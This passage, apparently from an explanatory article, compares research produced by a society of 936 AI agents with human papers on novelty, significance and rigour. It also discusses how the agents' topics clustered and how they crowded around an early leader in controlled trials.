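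Times Higher Education reports the study's finding that 89% of human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) explains that this comparison covers only continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. It compares 125 agent studies with 166 papers accepted at leading conferences.

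In a second comparison, which covered more subjects, two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 matched human preprints with authorship hidden. The average ratings in the table come from a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026).

| | Agent studies | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning: introduced something new | 20% | 89% |
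| Continual learning: proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |
| Blind rating: novelty (out of 10) | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Blind rating: significance (out of 10) | 7.04 | 7.34 |
| Blind rating: experimental rigour (out of 10) | 9.02 | 7.00 |

The gap is very large in the first comparison but small in the second. Accepted papers are a demanding standard because conferences select for new methods that beat a baseline. The agents also had less reason to propose fixes, because their community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones. They reported support for the main hypothesis in only 22.6% of their studies, and in most of their work on continual learning they diagnosed a problem in a test they had built.

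The preprints are a fairer comparison, but the raters may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference in novelty. All 21 of the text-only automatic judges that the project tested failed a basic check that used papers with scrambled words. The agents' real shortfall in new concepts is probably smaller than the gap between 20% and 89% suggests, but larger than 0.4 points out of 10.

According to the study, the agents covered about as wide a range of topics as people did, so the group would have scored as varied on a measure based on topics. But their studies clustered around small open-weight models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. Part of that clustering reflects the budgets, which mostly limited the agents to models of 14 billion parameters or fewer. Some may also come from the agents themselves, since about two-thirds of them ran on Claude models.

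The study didn't compare this group with a more varied one, so it can't show whether greater variety would have led to better findings. Its closest evidence comes from controlled trials in which some agents could see each other's scores. Those agents crowded around an early leader and explored less, as the April team without directions did. The April team with directions also shared its findings throughout, but it stayed spread out. Agents can therefore exchange results without all following the same lead, at least when each has been told to start somewhere different.
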